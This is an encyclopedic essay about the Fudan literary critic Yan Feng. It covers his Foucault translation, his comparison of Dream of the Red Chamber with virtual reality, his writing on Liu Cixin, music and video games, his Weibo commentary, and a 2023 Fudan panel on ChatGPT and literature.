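# Yan Feng (严锋): Fudan literature professor, critic and Weibo commentator

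## Education, Fudan career and literary scholarship

Yan Feng (严锋) is a Chinese literary scholar and critic who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai. He studies modern Chinese literature and comparative literature. He also writes essays on science fiction, music and video games, has edited a science magazine, and comments on technology on the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo.

People who don't read literary journals come across Yan through this other work. ChinaFile's *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, an English-language essay on the novelist Liu Cixin, uses Yan's summary of what Liu's Three-Body trilogy means and identifies him by his post in Fudan's Chinese department.

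Several Chinese academics share his name. Soochow University's *严锋* (2016) profiles a chemist who works on ionic polymers for batteries and wearable devices, and another Yan Feng is a physicist at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Neither is connected with the work described here.

### From Fudan to Harvard and back

Yan belongs to Fudan's Department of Chinese Language and Literature, where his two subjects have a long shared history. In *贾植芳先生诞辰110周年*, an account of an exhibition for the 110th anniversary of Jia Zhifang's birth, the university honours Jia, a writer, translator and former Fudan professor, as a founder of both disciplines in China. Yan's pairing of Chinese novels with foreign literature and theory therefore follows something of a tradition at Fudan.

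From January to November 2004 he was a visiting scholar in the United States at the Harvard-Yenching Institute, a foundation at Harvard that supports scholars from Asian universities. The institute's profile, *YAN Feng*, lists his field as modern Chinese and comparative literature and describes a particular interest in how literature and "other art forms" influence each other "in a reforming society". The reforms that began in 1978 changed who paid for books, films and music in China and what artists could put in them, so a scholar with that interest has to study the arts together.

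By 2020 Yan was a full professor who supervised doctoral students. The author's note to an article from that year lists his research fields as the history of literary relations between China and other countries, narrative in new media, and science fiction. His stated interest in "other art forms" had narrowed to new media, and science fiction was now a declared research field. He was also active in science fiction outside Fudan. At a conference in Hong Kong in the summer of 2018, he chaired a conversation between the science fiction writers Han Song, Egoyan Zheng and Chen Qiufan. Han took part by video from Beijing because he could not leave mainland China in time.

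### Translating Foucault

Yan's interest in foreign theory goes back at least to the 1990s. In 1997, the Shanghai People's Publishing House published *权力的眼睛* ("The Eye of Power"), his translation of a collection of interviews with Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian who studied how prisons, hospitals and asylums shape the people inside them. Foucault explained himself more plainly in interviews than in his books because interviewers pressed him.

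The collection shares its title with one interview, Foucault's *The Eye of Power* (reprinted 2002). In it, Foucault talks with Jean-Pierre Barou and the historian Michelle Perrot about the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century, and about the systems of power that have developed since.

In Bentham's prison plan, a ring of cells surrounds a central tower. Each cell has a window in its outer wall, so daylight makes the prisoner visible from the tower, while blinds hide the guard. Prisoners can never tell whether anyone is watching at a given moment, so the safe course is to behave as though someone always is. After a while the tower hardly needs a guard. Foucault was interested in how the arrangement of walls and light controls prisoners as chains and beatings once did. He also held that nobody owns such a machine, and that the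 people who run it are caught in it along with the people they watch.

English readers knew the interview from *Power/Knowledge*, Colin Gordon's selection of Foucault's interviews and other writings from 1972 to 1977. Readers in mainland China had to wait until 1999 for Sanlian's edition of *Discipline and Punish*, which contains Foucault's full argument about the Panopticon. Assuming Yan's volume includes the interview it is named after, it gave them the idea two years earlier and in an easier form.

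This book may have influenced Yan's later criticism. Foucault reads the plan of a building as closely as other people read a treatise, and a literary critic does something similar when he writes about a garden or a video game. The resemblance is only suggestive, because translators do not always adopt the methods of the people they translate.

### Reading literature alongside other media

Cross-media criticism studies literature together with other forms such as music, film and games. European scholars usually call the field intermediality. In *Literature in the expanded field*, Baetens and Sánchez-Mesa Martínez place it where literary theory and comparative literature meet, and trace the major shifts in comparative literature back to at least the late 1970s. The field now has its own textbooks, including *Intermedial Studies*, which begins with the dimensions that make up any media product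 and then covers cases from Sherlock Holmes to football, vlogs and videogames.

The dimensions keep the comparison from being a loose analogy. A widely used list, from the Swedish scholar Lars Elleström, has four: what the thing is physically made of, which senses it reaches, how it is laid out in space and time, and what kinds of signs it uses. A critic picks an effect that two media share, describes how each produces it in terms of these dimensions, and then returns to the literary text with the difference in mind.

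A virtual reality headset creates the sense of being inside a place by redrawing the picture whenever the wearer's head turns. A novel must create it with only words in a fixed order. It can't show everything at once, so the writer must decide what to hold back and when to reveal it.

In chapter 17 of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, Cao Xueqin's eighteenth-century novel about the decline of a great family, the father of the young hero, Jia Baoyu, leads a party through the family's new garden before anyone has lived in it. Just inside the gate, an artificial hill blocks the view. The guests approve, because seeing the whole garden at a glance would spoil the pleasure. They then walk from place to place, and Baoyu proposes names for what they find. Someone who has played video games will probably recognise the controlled reveal and notice that the reader learns the garden as a route, the way a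 player learns a map. A reader who compares the chapter only with other novels may see it as a long description with some poetry contests.

### *Dream of the Red Chamber* as virtual reality

Yan's own comparison of this novel with virtual reality, *假作真时真亦假* (Yan, 2020), is a sixteen-page article at the front of an issue of the Chinese Comparative Literature Association's journal, under the heading of literary interpretation in the digital age. The title is half of a couplet from the novel and means roughly "when the false is taken for true, the true is also false". In the story, the couplet stands at the gateway to the Land of Illusion, which characters visit in dreams.

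Yan argues partly from the novel's resemblance to virtual reality. It has an immersive narrative, a panoramic scope and a life-world one can interact with, and he sees today's virtual reality works as growing out of the same quest for virtuality. This resemblance alone would be a weak argument, because *War and Peace* is also immersive and panoramic, as is any very long novel that people love.

Yan's stronger claim is that *Dream of the Red Chamber* treats the virtual as a basic part of reality and the fundamental way into it. He argues that the novel builds on this idea to create a kind of interactivity peculiar to literature, which combines immersion, cognition and transcendence despite the tensions among them. In other words, a person becomes absorbed in an illusion, comes to understand something through it, and gets beyond it.

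The book supports this claim rather well. In chapter 5 Baoyu falls asleep and dreams that he visits the Land of Illusion, where a fairy lets him look through registers of verse that foretell the fates of the women around him. He cannot understand the verses, but the rest of the novel bears them out, so the most accurate information anyone in the story receives about real life comes from a dream. On the garden walk in chapter 17, Baoyu stops in front of a stone archway and feels that he has seen it before, though he cannot think when. It resembles the gateway in his dream, so the real archway seems like a copy of the illusory one.

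In the darker Chapter 12, a Daoist priest gives a magic mirror to Jia Rui, a young relative sick with desire for a married woman, and warns him to look only into the back. The back shows him a skull. The front shows the woman beckoning, and he enters the mirror to be with her again and again until he dies. When his family tries to burn the mirror, a voice inside it protests that they were the ones who took the false for the true. Jia Rui dies because he has the immersion in Yan's formula without its other two parts.

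Readers have always known that the novel plays on truth and illusion, because Cao built the play into the characters' names. The family name Jia sounds like the word for "false", and the name of a second family, Zhen, sounds like "true". Buddhist and Daoist ideas about the emptiness of appearances also explain a good deal of it. A sceptic might therefore say that none of this needs virtual reality, but the newer vocabulary adds practical questions that the older one tends to leave out: who controls what the visitor sees, whether he can change anything, and how he gets out. Calling both episodes "illusion" makes them look more alike than they are, since Baoyu wakes in terror and Jia Rui never gets out.

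Yan's comparison between the novel and virtual reality is weaker on interactivity than on immersion. In a game, the player's actions change what happens next. Baoyu acts inside his dream and Jia Rui steps into his mirror, but the reader cannot change the words on the page. Yan must therefore mean another kind of interactivity, perhaps the work readers have to do each time a woman dies or marries, when they turn back to the verses of chapter 5 and work out which lines were about her. This is real participation, and few novels require so much of it, but it is still interpretation and does not change the story.

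Yan also intends the comparison as a source of ideas about where virtual reality and literary art are heading, and its looseness does less harm there. Being convincing is only a third of the standard Yan draws from Cao, so Jia Rui's mirror would fail it despite being perfectly convincing from the front. An engineer, by contrast, can measure how convincing a headset is and would naturally treat a more convincing one as better.

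## Criticism of science fiction, music and video games

In 2008 Yan wrote a preface, *光荣与梦想* ("Glory and Dreams"), for a collection of prize-winning stories by Liu Cixin, who had taken up writing while working as a computer programmer at a power plant. Yan wrote that Liu had "single-handedly" raised Chinese science fiction to world level. At the time, Liu had not yet finished the Three-Body trilogy, and it had no English edition.

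### A genre that critics ignored

This was an unusual thing for a literature professor to say in 2008, because hardly any of his colleagues paid attention to science fiction. Song Mingwei (2016), in *再現「不可見」之物*, dates the change to June 2010, when a conference in Shanghai on the new century's literature invited two science fiction writers, Han Song and Fei Dao. Fei Dao compared the genre to a lonely army lying in ambush on a moor few people cared about. He said it might one day charge out and change everything, or it might die there, talking to itself. Over the next year or so, several literary journals ran articles on science fiction.

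Science fiction had long been neglected in China. Reformers in the last years of the Qing dynasty used it to imagine a new China, but after the May Fourth Movement of 1919 realism became dominant and the genre almost vanished. Under socialism it became a branch of children's literature, meant to spread scientific knowledge and correct ideology.

A revival in the late 1970s led to a quarrel over whether science fiction belonged to science or to literature. 詹玲 (Zhan Ling, 2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型*, argues that the quarrel did some good by making writers think about literary quality again. In 1983 the Communist Party campaigned against "spiritual pollution", meaning ideas it considered decadent or Western. Nearly all the science fiction magazines then closed. The only one to survive, in Chengdu, became *Science Fiction World* in 1991 and was the genre's only base for more than a decade.

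As Song points out, each new generation had largely forgotten the one before and had to invent the genre again. A critic who came to Liu in 2008 therefore had no continuous tradition to place him in, which probably made it easier to see him as a lone hero.

### Did Liu do it alone?

Liu completed the trilogy in 2010. Ken Liu's English translation of the first volume appeared in 2014 and won the Hugo Award in August 2015, the first time the award had gone to a novel not originally written in English. Song wrote in 2016 that Yan's verdict had not been an exaggeration.

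Yan gave his reasons on Weibo when the news came through, and 许旸 (Xu Yang) reported them in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*. He called the Hugo the Nobel Prize of science fiction, and thought it purer than the Nobel because it rewards imagination, which he saw as the essence of the genre. He wrote that the trilogy's picture of the universe extends to the nature of time and the secret of creation. He also thought Liu had deliberately kept his distance from Western myth and found the way to a new "Chinese myth".

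The last volume shows what he had in mind. The universe begins with ten dimensions, without time or boundaries. Its first intelligent beings fight by lowering the number of dimensions in their enemies' space, and the three-dimensional universe that humans know is what remains after these wars. Eventually someone throws a small, paper-thin sheet at the solar system, which collapses into a flat picture with every atom in its proper place. Liu uses physics where older creation stories use gods, and he works out the consequences in detail, including snowflakes that become as big as moons.

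That is good evidence for Yan's point about imagination, but weaker support for calling it "Chinese". A paradise ruined by its inhabitants is one of the most familiar plots in Western myth. Liu's version has no creator and no sin, but a lot of Western science fiction also leaves them out. Liu describes finishing Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, going outside and feeling the ground turn into an endless white plane on which he stood alone under the stars. He says the night sky never looked the same to him again.

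"Single-handedly" is harder to defend. Song accepts the praise but objects to treating Liu as the genre's only hero, and readers commonly group Liu with Han Song and Wang Jinkang as its "Big Three". Han's *Subway* opens with a clerk who catches the last train home and finds that it never stops. The other passengers are asleep, and small figures are packing them into glass bottles. When he gets out and tries to warn people, nobody believes him. Chen Qiufan, a younger writer, sets *Waste Tide* among migrant workers who take apart the world's discarded electronics in a poisoned southern town. Both books are about Chinese society and lack Liu's cosmic scale. Yan knows this wider group, having chaired the 2018 conversation in which Han and Chen took part.

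Liu's account of his own career also suggests that other people contributed to his success. He told Xu that he spent some time studying what *Science Fiction World* wanted before submitting to it in 1999. He then sent in five stories, each on a different topic of the day, dividing them among different editors, and the magazine printed them all. He revised his novel *Supernova Era* through several drafts with editors' advice and reluctantly cut a section near the end. He also called Ken Liu's translation of *The Three-Body Problem* nearly perfect, and most Hugo voters must have known the book only in that translation.

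吕晨菲 and 方维保 (Lü Chenfei and Fang Weibao, 2025) give the magazine still more credit in *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究*. They argue that *Science Fiction World* made the genre commercially successful by operating as a business, training a "new generation" of professional writers and moving into book publishing. Their study ends in 2006, the year the magazine began to serialise *The Three-Body Problem*, the Liu novel that drew foreign readers' attention.

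A more modest version of Yan's claim is still defensible, and Liu offers it some support. He complained to Xu that many Chinese authors have little desire to create their own worlds and are content to tell stories in worlds made by others. Liu is not neutral about his competitors, but if he is right, this helps explain why one writer who did build a world stood out so much.

It is also unclear how long Liu's work will stay at "world level". In 2016, after physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves, which he had already used in his fiction, Liu told 文汇报 (*Wenhui Daily*, 2016) that most science fiction shines only in its own moment. Either the technology comes true and the story becomes ordinary, or science refutes it and the story's world stops feeling real. He compared mainstream literature to strong liquor, which improves with keeping, and science fiction to fresh draught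 beer. A critic who wants to rank Liu with the great novelists therefore has to find something in his work that will last.

### Everyday life and the stars

In April 2023 the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (*Xinmin Weekly*) printed a discussion between Yan and Ma Boyong, a popular novelist best known for historical thrillers. Yan observed that people speak of European, Japanese and American science fiction, and asked what a Chinese kind would be.

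Yan argued that Western science fiction grew out of a religious longing for a world beyond this one. China has no such tradition, and he wondered whether Chinese readers therefore lack a concern for the afterlife, or even for the stars. His answer was that everyday life can provide the connection. His example was Tianrui Shuofu, a younger author who sets science fiction in Nanjing, where Yan once lived and whose dialect he still speaks a little. When the characters pass Yueya Lake, Xinjiekou or the Drum Tower, he knows the places and feels that he is in the story. He said people used to think of everyday life as going to work and clocking in, but that time spent online is life too.

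The Nanjing example is weak evidence for a national type, because readers everywhere enjoy seeing a city they know in a strange story. In 1898 H. G. Wells landed his Martians on a common outside Woking and marched them through the Surrey suburbs, and readers who lived there presumably felt much as Yan did. The account also fits poorly with his 2015 Weibo post, in which he attributed the Chinese character of Liu's work to a new myth about the creation of the universe, which sounds a lot like concern for the stars.

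Ma's contributions raise two difficulties for the argument, though he was not trying to refute it. He thought older Chinese science fiction had felt foreign, with Western names, foreign settings and prose that read like a translation, and he welcomed the change in Tianrui Shuofu's generation. But he also found precedents in China's past, such as a Tang dynasty tale in which travellers reach the sky and learn of craftsmen who repair the moon. That such a story existed more than a thousand years ago suggests that Yan's contrast with the West is too sharp.

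According to *Xinmin Weekly*, Ma also held that a story should above all give readers something outside their experience. His favourite was *Dragon's Egg*, by the American physicist Robert Forward, about creatures that evolve on the surface of a neutron star, where gravity is 67 billion times as strong as on Earth. They live so fast that within a few human years they learn human science, surpass the humans who taught them and leave.

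Yan agreed, citing an old formula from Chinese criticism that literature is about "familiar strangers". He said a story needs both familiarity and strangeness, in a balance that shifts from one period to another. He pointed out that even Liu's aliens have an everyday life of sorts. Liu describes how they dehydrate themselves to survive their planet's disasters, and readers understand this by comparing it with their own lives. Yan added that reality may be more shocking when seen through science fiction than through realism, because science fiction magnifies what it shows.

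Yan loved the collision between the earthy and the cosmic in Liu's work, and his best examples came from the shorter fiction. *The Village Teacher*, from the collection he had introduced in 2008, is set for half its length in a poor Chinese village before it links the pupils' fate to a war at the centre of the galaxy. In *Taking Care of God*, God turns up at a farmhouse in northern China. The woman of the house is polite at first, but starts giving him dirty looks as he keeps eating her food.

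These stories make a better case than the Nanjing example, because the reader doesn't need to have been to Nanjing. They also help Yan answer Liu's comparison to draught beer. Physicists may make a star weapon look silly, but readers will recognise an unwelcome dinner guest for a long time. The idea convincingly describes what Liu does well in these two stories, but it is still too broad to define Chinese science fiction, and I expect *Dragon's Egg* would be a counterexample to any rule that the genre must be familiar.

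Yan gave another example from his childhood, when he had loved radio. He remembered a magazine called *Radio*. A radio was an ordinary household object that picked up signals from far away, and he said a small one could turn dreams into something real.

### Music and Xin Fengnian

Yan's interest in music may also date from his childhood. His father was reportedly Xin Fengnian (1923–2013), a well-known essayist on classical music. Xin's real name was Yan Shunxi, and his pen name imitates the sound of the English word "symphony".

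*夜合花开香满庭* (谭苦盦, Tan Ku'an, 2023) gathers examples of how Xin read and listened. For instance, he remembered an early Chinese translation of Victor Hugo's *Notre-Dame de Paris* chiefly for the long passage in which the hunchback climbs the tower and rings the bells. He found music as well as poetry in the prose. This way of reading is close to Yan's cross-media criticism, but without the theory.

The other example is Chen Gexin's *Roses Bloom Everywhere*, a pop song from wartime Shanghai. Xin thought that the tune's beauty lay in something frail and touching beneath its plainness, and that old people who had known the city in those years would never forget it. The novelist Eileen Chang had heard the song through her window one rainy night during a blackout, shortly before the siren of a Japanese police car. She could not imagine roses opening on such a night, yet the singer's thin, cheerful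 voice comforted her. Chang said that she didn't much like music and that all of it was sad. Xin thought that she understood it, and Tan connects this with his idea that music carries the "harmony" of a particular time and place.

Many critics would object to this way of listening. The Viennese writer Eduard Hanslick argued in 1854 that the beauty of music lies in the notes and their movement. On his view, the police siren is part of Chang's biography and should be left out of an account of the song. Xin has a partial defence because he also described the melody. It was plain and frail, the kind of tune that a wartime night could change for someone, and a military march would have sounded quite different through that window.

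Yan responds to Tianrui Shuofu's Nanjing in much the same way, letting his memories of the city influence his judgement of the story. This makes his criticism lively, but readers without those memories have to trust his account of the effect. He may not have learned the habit from Xin, since many essayists write this way.

### Games as works

People who wrote about video games in China had to argue that their subject deserved attention, which music critics could assume. The magazine *Game Criticism* published its first issue in September 2000, a few months after the government banned the sale of game consoles. Its editors complained that newspapers and television had started to call games "electronic heroin". That label implied that nearly every computer user in the country was an addict, since the editors estimated that people had played games on 90 per cent of personal computers.

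indienova's *Editor’s notes on the first issue of Game Criticism* also translates the rules the editors set for their writers. A game was a "commodity" but also a "work", and a critic should try to understand what its author intended and what in it might last. The magazine promised to keep its distance from developers and not to live on advertising. It closed in 2003 and came back in 2006. Even in 2017, when indienova, a Chinese website for independent games, began to collect two decades of such writing, its editors described game criticism as "barely recognized" as a literary genre. Most of it was in fan magazines, forums and blogs.

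Yan came to games as a literature professor. "Game" is one of the keywords of 严 (Yan, 2020), his article on *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and comparing games with a canonical novel presents them as respectable. In conversation in 2023, he praised a heroine of Tianrui Shuofu's by likening her to a video game character, which other professors might have meant as an insult. He said she was also a real girl of the new era, neither frail nor muscle-bound, whom a reader could meet as an equal.

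The virtual reality game in *The Three-Body Problem* shows most clearly what a game can do that a novel can't. Its players enter a world where the sun behaves unpredictably and, in the guise of historical figures such as Copernicus, Newton and Einstein, try to work out the pattern. When they get it wrong, civilisations burn or freeze. Eventually they understand that the planet has three suns and that no reliable calendar is possible. Readers of the novel watch other people discover this, whereas someone playing the game would have to make the wrong prediction and lose a civilisation themselves.

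That power also worries people, because a player who can act may not want to stop. Yan's reading of *Dream of the Red Chamber* implies that a game that merely keeps people playing has the same fault as Jia Rui's mirror, because immersion is all it offers. This is a better answer to the worry than denying that games can do harm, and it would count against many profitable games. It doesn't help a parent judge whether four hours a day is too much, because that depends on evidence about players, which criticism can't provide.

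The charge of triviality has weakened faster, partly because of games' commercial success. *Black Myth: Wukong*, a Chinese game that draws on the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*, came out on 20 August 2024 and sold more than 4.5 million copies on its first day. *借力游戏科技* (2024), a policy digest on the Culture Ministry's website, soon cited it as proof that game technology can carry traditional culture to young people and foreigners. The change is also visible in academia. That November, Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Specialist Lectures (4)* (2024) advertised a talk by Sun Jing, a game scholar with more than sixty articles, on how to reflect critically on games.

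Gu (2018), in *Digital Games, Science Fiction and the Death of Literature*, describes falling enrolments and a shrinking public for literature in both East and West, which give literature departments their own reasons to take an interest in science fiction and games. Yan responds cheerfully to the same situation. He told Ma that readers could once be satisfied with *Dream of the Red Chamber*, but today they need a science fiction version of it and a "cyber" *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*.

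*Black Myth* let people see what such a remake gains and loses. 文汇报 (*Wenhui Daily*, 2024) reported that much of the argument among critics was about whether the player's character has any right to kill the demons he meets, because the game is vague about his reasons. The newspaper also cited the game scholar Ian Bogost, who thinks that games are better without stories and should stop trying to outdo Hollywood. On his view, the critics were expecting *Black Myth* to do what a novel does.

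The complaint is hard to dismiss that way because it arises from a distinctive feature of games, which is that the player carries out the action. A reader of *Journey to the West* can approve or disapprove when the Monkey King kills demons to protect a monk on a pilgrimage, but a player of *Black Myth* has to do the killing to continue the game.

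## Science writing and Weibo commentary on technology

Yan's enthusiasm for technology goes back to his childhood love of radio. The magazine he remembered from those years, *Radio*, dates from 1955 and published circuit designs that hobbyists could build at home, so readers learned how devices worked by building them. Yan later edited a science magazine and began to comment on technology on Weibo, where he can reach people who don't read comparative literature journals.

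### Technology and old dreams

Yan told Ma Boyong in their Xinmin Weekly (2023) conversation that radio connected ordinary life with something romantic. Ma knows a lot about radio and has written a short history of it.

The two men had already discussed the same idea on a larger scale. Readers of old novels such as *Water Margin* find them true to life but heavy. People want reality, but they also want to turn a somersault of 108,000 li (about 54,000 kilometres), as the Monkey King does, or to seize the moon, as in a poem by Mao Zedong. Realism and fantasy used to diverge, the argument goes, but science and technology have now brought them together by making the old dreams come true. Ma thought the greatest charm of science fiction was that a technology in a good story may exist some years later.

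This leaves out who controls the machine. Shortwave radio fulfilled the dream of hearing distant voices, but in Mao's time a Chinese listener could go to prison for tuning in to a foreign "enemy station". Yan's article on *Dream of the Red Chamber* suggests another reason for caution, because Jia Rui's mirror gives him what he dreams of and he dies of it.

Most radios also only receive. Yan told Ma that time online is now part of life, and on Weibo the listener can broadcast.

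### Criticism in 140 characters

Weibo started in 2009 and limited ordinary posts to 140 characters until early 2016. Chinese needs fewer characters than English needs letters, so a post could hold up to a paragraph, which is enough for a critic to give a verdict and a comparison but too short for a close reading.

When Liu Cixin won the Hugo in 2015, Yan used Weibo to compare the award with the Nobel. *Wenhui Daily* passed the comparison on to people who did not follow him. It shows how Weibo commentary can be useful, since many of the newspaper's readers had presumably never heard of the Hugo.

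They learn little from it beyond the prize's prestige. The Swedish Academy gives the Nobel to a writer, usually for a life's work, and deliberates in private. The Hugo for best novel goes to a single book, and anyone who buys a membership of the World Science Fiction Convention can vote.

Yan also thought the Hugo was purer than the Nobel because it rewards imagination. He said so in 2015, when two campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, had organised their supporters to nominate the same works because they objected to the politics of recent winners. Their candidates filled much of the shortlist. Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* missed the original list and was added only because Marko Kloos, a novelist the campaigns had backed, withdrew his own book. The voters then gave no award in five categories. None of this counts against Liu's novel, but people were plainly voting about more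 than imagination.

Yan's judgement that Liu had found a new Chinese myth also reached English readers through ChinaFile's essay, which quotes him in very similar words. There he says the first volume of the trilogy reflects on history, the second goes beyond morality, and the third takes both further, into a complete sociology, psychology and ecology of the universe. He then asks whether all this is just a "pointless exercise of technique".

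He clearly expects the answer to be no, though a reader who finds Liu's characters thin may well say yes. The longer version gives that reader something to argue with, since "Chinese myth" looks like the conclusion of a reading of three novels. The phrase looks more like a slogan when it appears on its own in a short post.

### The price of a large audience

Weibo users call a verified account with a very large following a "Big V", after the badge beside its name. Journalists notice what these accounts post, and newspapers can print a remark within a day. This can appeal to academics who wait a year or more for a journal to print an article.

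In August 2013 China's internet regulator met a group of well-known Big Vs and asked them to respect "seven bottom lines", which included the socialist system and the national interest. The following month, the country's highest court and prosecutor announced that someone who posted a defamatory falsehood could go to prison if other users reposted it 500 times or viewed it 5,000 times. A Big V could reach both figures within hours, though most people would never reach either.

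Fame does not seem to make these users more public-spirited. Xue-Fei Yan and Cheng-Jun Wang (2021) studied how Big Vs take part in public affairs on Weibo and stated their conclusion in the title, *With Greater Popularity Comes Less Responsibility*. Fear of punishment could explain this pattern. Money could too, because someone who lives on advertising has good reason to avoid subjects that divide his followers. A professor has a salary and can worry less about advertisers, but his university may receive complaints about him.

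Technology is a fairly safe subject in these conditions, since a critic can call a headset disappointing without offending the government. ChatGPT was a more sensitive subject. OpenAI, the American company that makes it, did not offer it in mainland China, so people there had to get around the restrictions to try it.

### ChatGPT comes to Fudan

ChatGPT became a hot topic on Chinese social media after the Spring Festival in January 2023, according to What's on Weibo's *China Tech* coverage, and users shared its poems about Chinese cities and its suggestions for breakfast. They discussed it about sixteen times as much as Ernie Bot, Baidu's rival chatbot. Some hoped that it would improve education, while others feared that it would encourage cheating or make people feel inferior. Most were neutral, and opinion became more favourable as the systems improved.

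In February 2023 a Fudan team led by the computer scientist Qiu Xipeng opened the university's own chatbot, MOSS, to the public, and so many people tried it that the servers failed almost at once. The team named it after the computer in the *Wandering Earth* films, which are based on a story by Liu Cixin. The second film had come out that Spring Festival.

On 1 April Yan and Qiu joined a panel called "Beyond ChatGPT". The other guests were Zhang Cheng, a professor in the School of Management, which organised the event, and Shen Libin, the founder of a Shanghai technology company and an alumnus of Fudan's camp for technology entrepreneurs. The panel discussed whether language models would rewrite human civilisation once they were aligned with human values and ways of thinking and used in the real world.

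Fudan University (2023) reported the answers in its newspaper as the guests' shared opinions, without saying who said what. The answers show what kind of discussion Yan joined, but they can't be taken as his personal views.

The guests had no doubt that language models would overturn every industry. They also said that AI could not replace people at work, because humans are flexible and would use AI to do their jobs better. These predictions are harder to reconcile than they sound, because an AI assistant that lets one copywriter do the work of three may leave the other two needing new jobs, even if it doesn't replace copywriting as an occupation.

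The panel accepted that machines could take over a large share of repetitive labour, and expected people to move to more active work. But by December 2026, AI systems were also doing work that was not repetitive in the panel's sense. They were finishing programming jobs that take a skilled person more than a day, and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

The guests were confident partly because they believed that humans and AI advance in different ways. They said ChatGPT can summarise what humans already know, but humans have always advanced by observing the world and reasoning about it, never by processing huge amounts of data with complex models.

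A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a model needs, but this doesn't mean that models can't match people's abilities. The computer Deep Blue examined around 200 million chess positions a second, which no human player has ever done, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The panel thought that AI had so far developed within manageable limits, and that laws, government attention and public acceptance would all begin to affect it once it became a kind of infrastructure. The government moved sooner than this suggests, when hardly anyone could have called chatbots infrastructure. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, ten days after the panel met, and a revised version took effect in August.

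### Can AI help a novelist?

The panel was more cautious about literature, Yan's own field. The guests were sure that ChatGPT could be a good writing assistant, and they expected it to affect creative writing as well as research and teaching in Chinese. But they said that literature and art require imagination and creativity, and that people could not yet rely completely on ChatGPT in the humanities and social sciences.

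The prediction about writing assistants was right. The warning is harder to test because it covers only relying on them "completely", which no sensible scholar does even with a human assistant.

Three days later Ma Boyong gave a lecture at Fudan, and his account of his own work suggests a different view of where a writer needs help. He had written *The Lychees of Chang'an* in eleven days, starting from a line by the Tang poet Du Mu about a horseman who brings lychees to the emperor's favourite consort, Yang Guifei. Her love of lychees was well known, but Ma wondered who had carried them, and how.

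He could write so quickly because he had spent more than ten years gathering material. He had visited museums and historic sites, talked to fruit growers and studied the route on maps. According to Fudan University's report, he told the students that wild ideas are common, but that enough knowledge to support one and the ability to turn it into a story are valuable.

If Ma is right that ideas are easy to come by and knowledge is scarce, the panel was wrong to defend imagination as the thing a writer can't get from a machine. A language model has absorbed more about Tang roads and the handling of fruit than any novelist could, but in 2023 ChatGPT often made things up in the same confident tone it used for facts.

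A novelist can tolerate some of that. Ma's rule for historical fiction is to keep the major events true and invent freely among the minor ones, so a novel can have an invented innkeeper but not an invented emperor. A literary scholar can tolerate less, because one made-up quotation from *Dream of the Red Chamber* can discredit an article. Checking every quotation uses up some of the time the assistant saved.

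Ma's example partly supports the panel's side. Plenty of people had known the famous line about a consort's smile for years without asking about the rider. Ma might have learned from a model how far a horse could travel in a day, but he still had to read the line and become curious about the rider.

*When literature meets AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes how Chen Qiufan, who wrote *Waste Tide*, experimented with writing alongside DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in the autumn of 2025. They alternated sentences, starting with Chen. He soon noticed that whenever DeepSeek suggested a direction, he deliberately went the other way.

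The result was a short story, *The Magic Brush*, about a blocked writer who turns to an AI writing tool. Chinese readers will know the title from a children's story about a boy called Ma Liang, whose brush makes whatever he paints real. Yan and Ma had discussed the same wish, for a machine or a charm that turns dreams into things. Zhu warns that Chen's version is not a fairy tale about machines helping people write masterpieces.

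Chen's method fits the old formula Yan had quoted to Ma, that literature is about "familiar strangers". DeepSeek supplied the familiar continuation, which helped Chen write a strange one. Showing a writer what to avoid is an odd but real use for an assistant.

It is weaker evidence that the model lacked imagination, because once Chen had got into the habit of refusing, Chen was as likely to reject a good suggestion as a dull one. A fairer test would show readers both continuations at each turn, without saying which was Chen's, and ask which story they wanted to keep reading.
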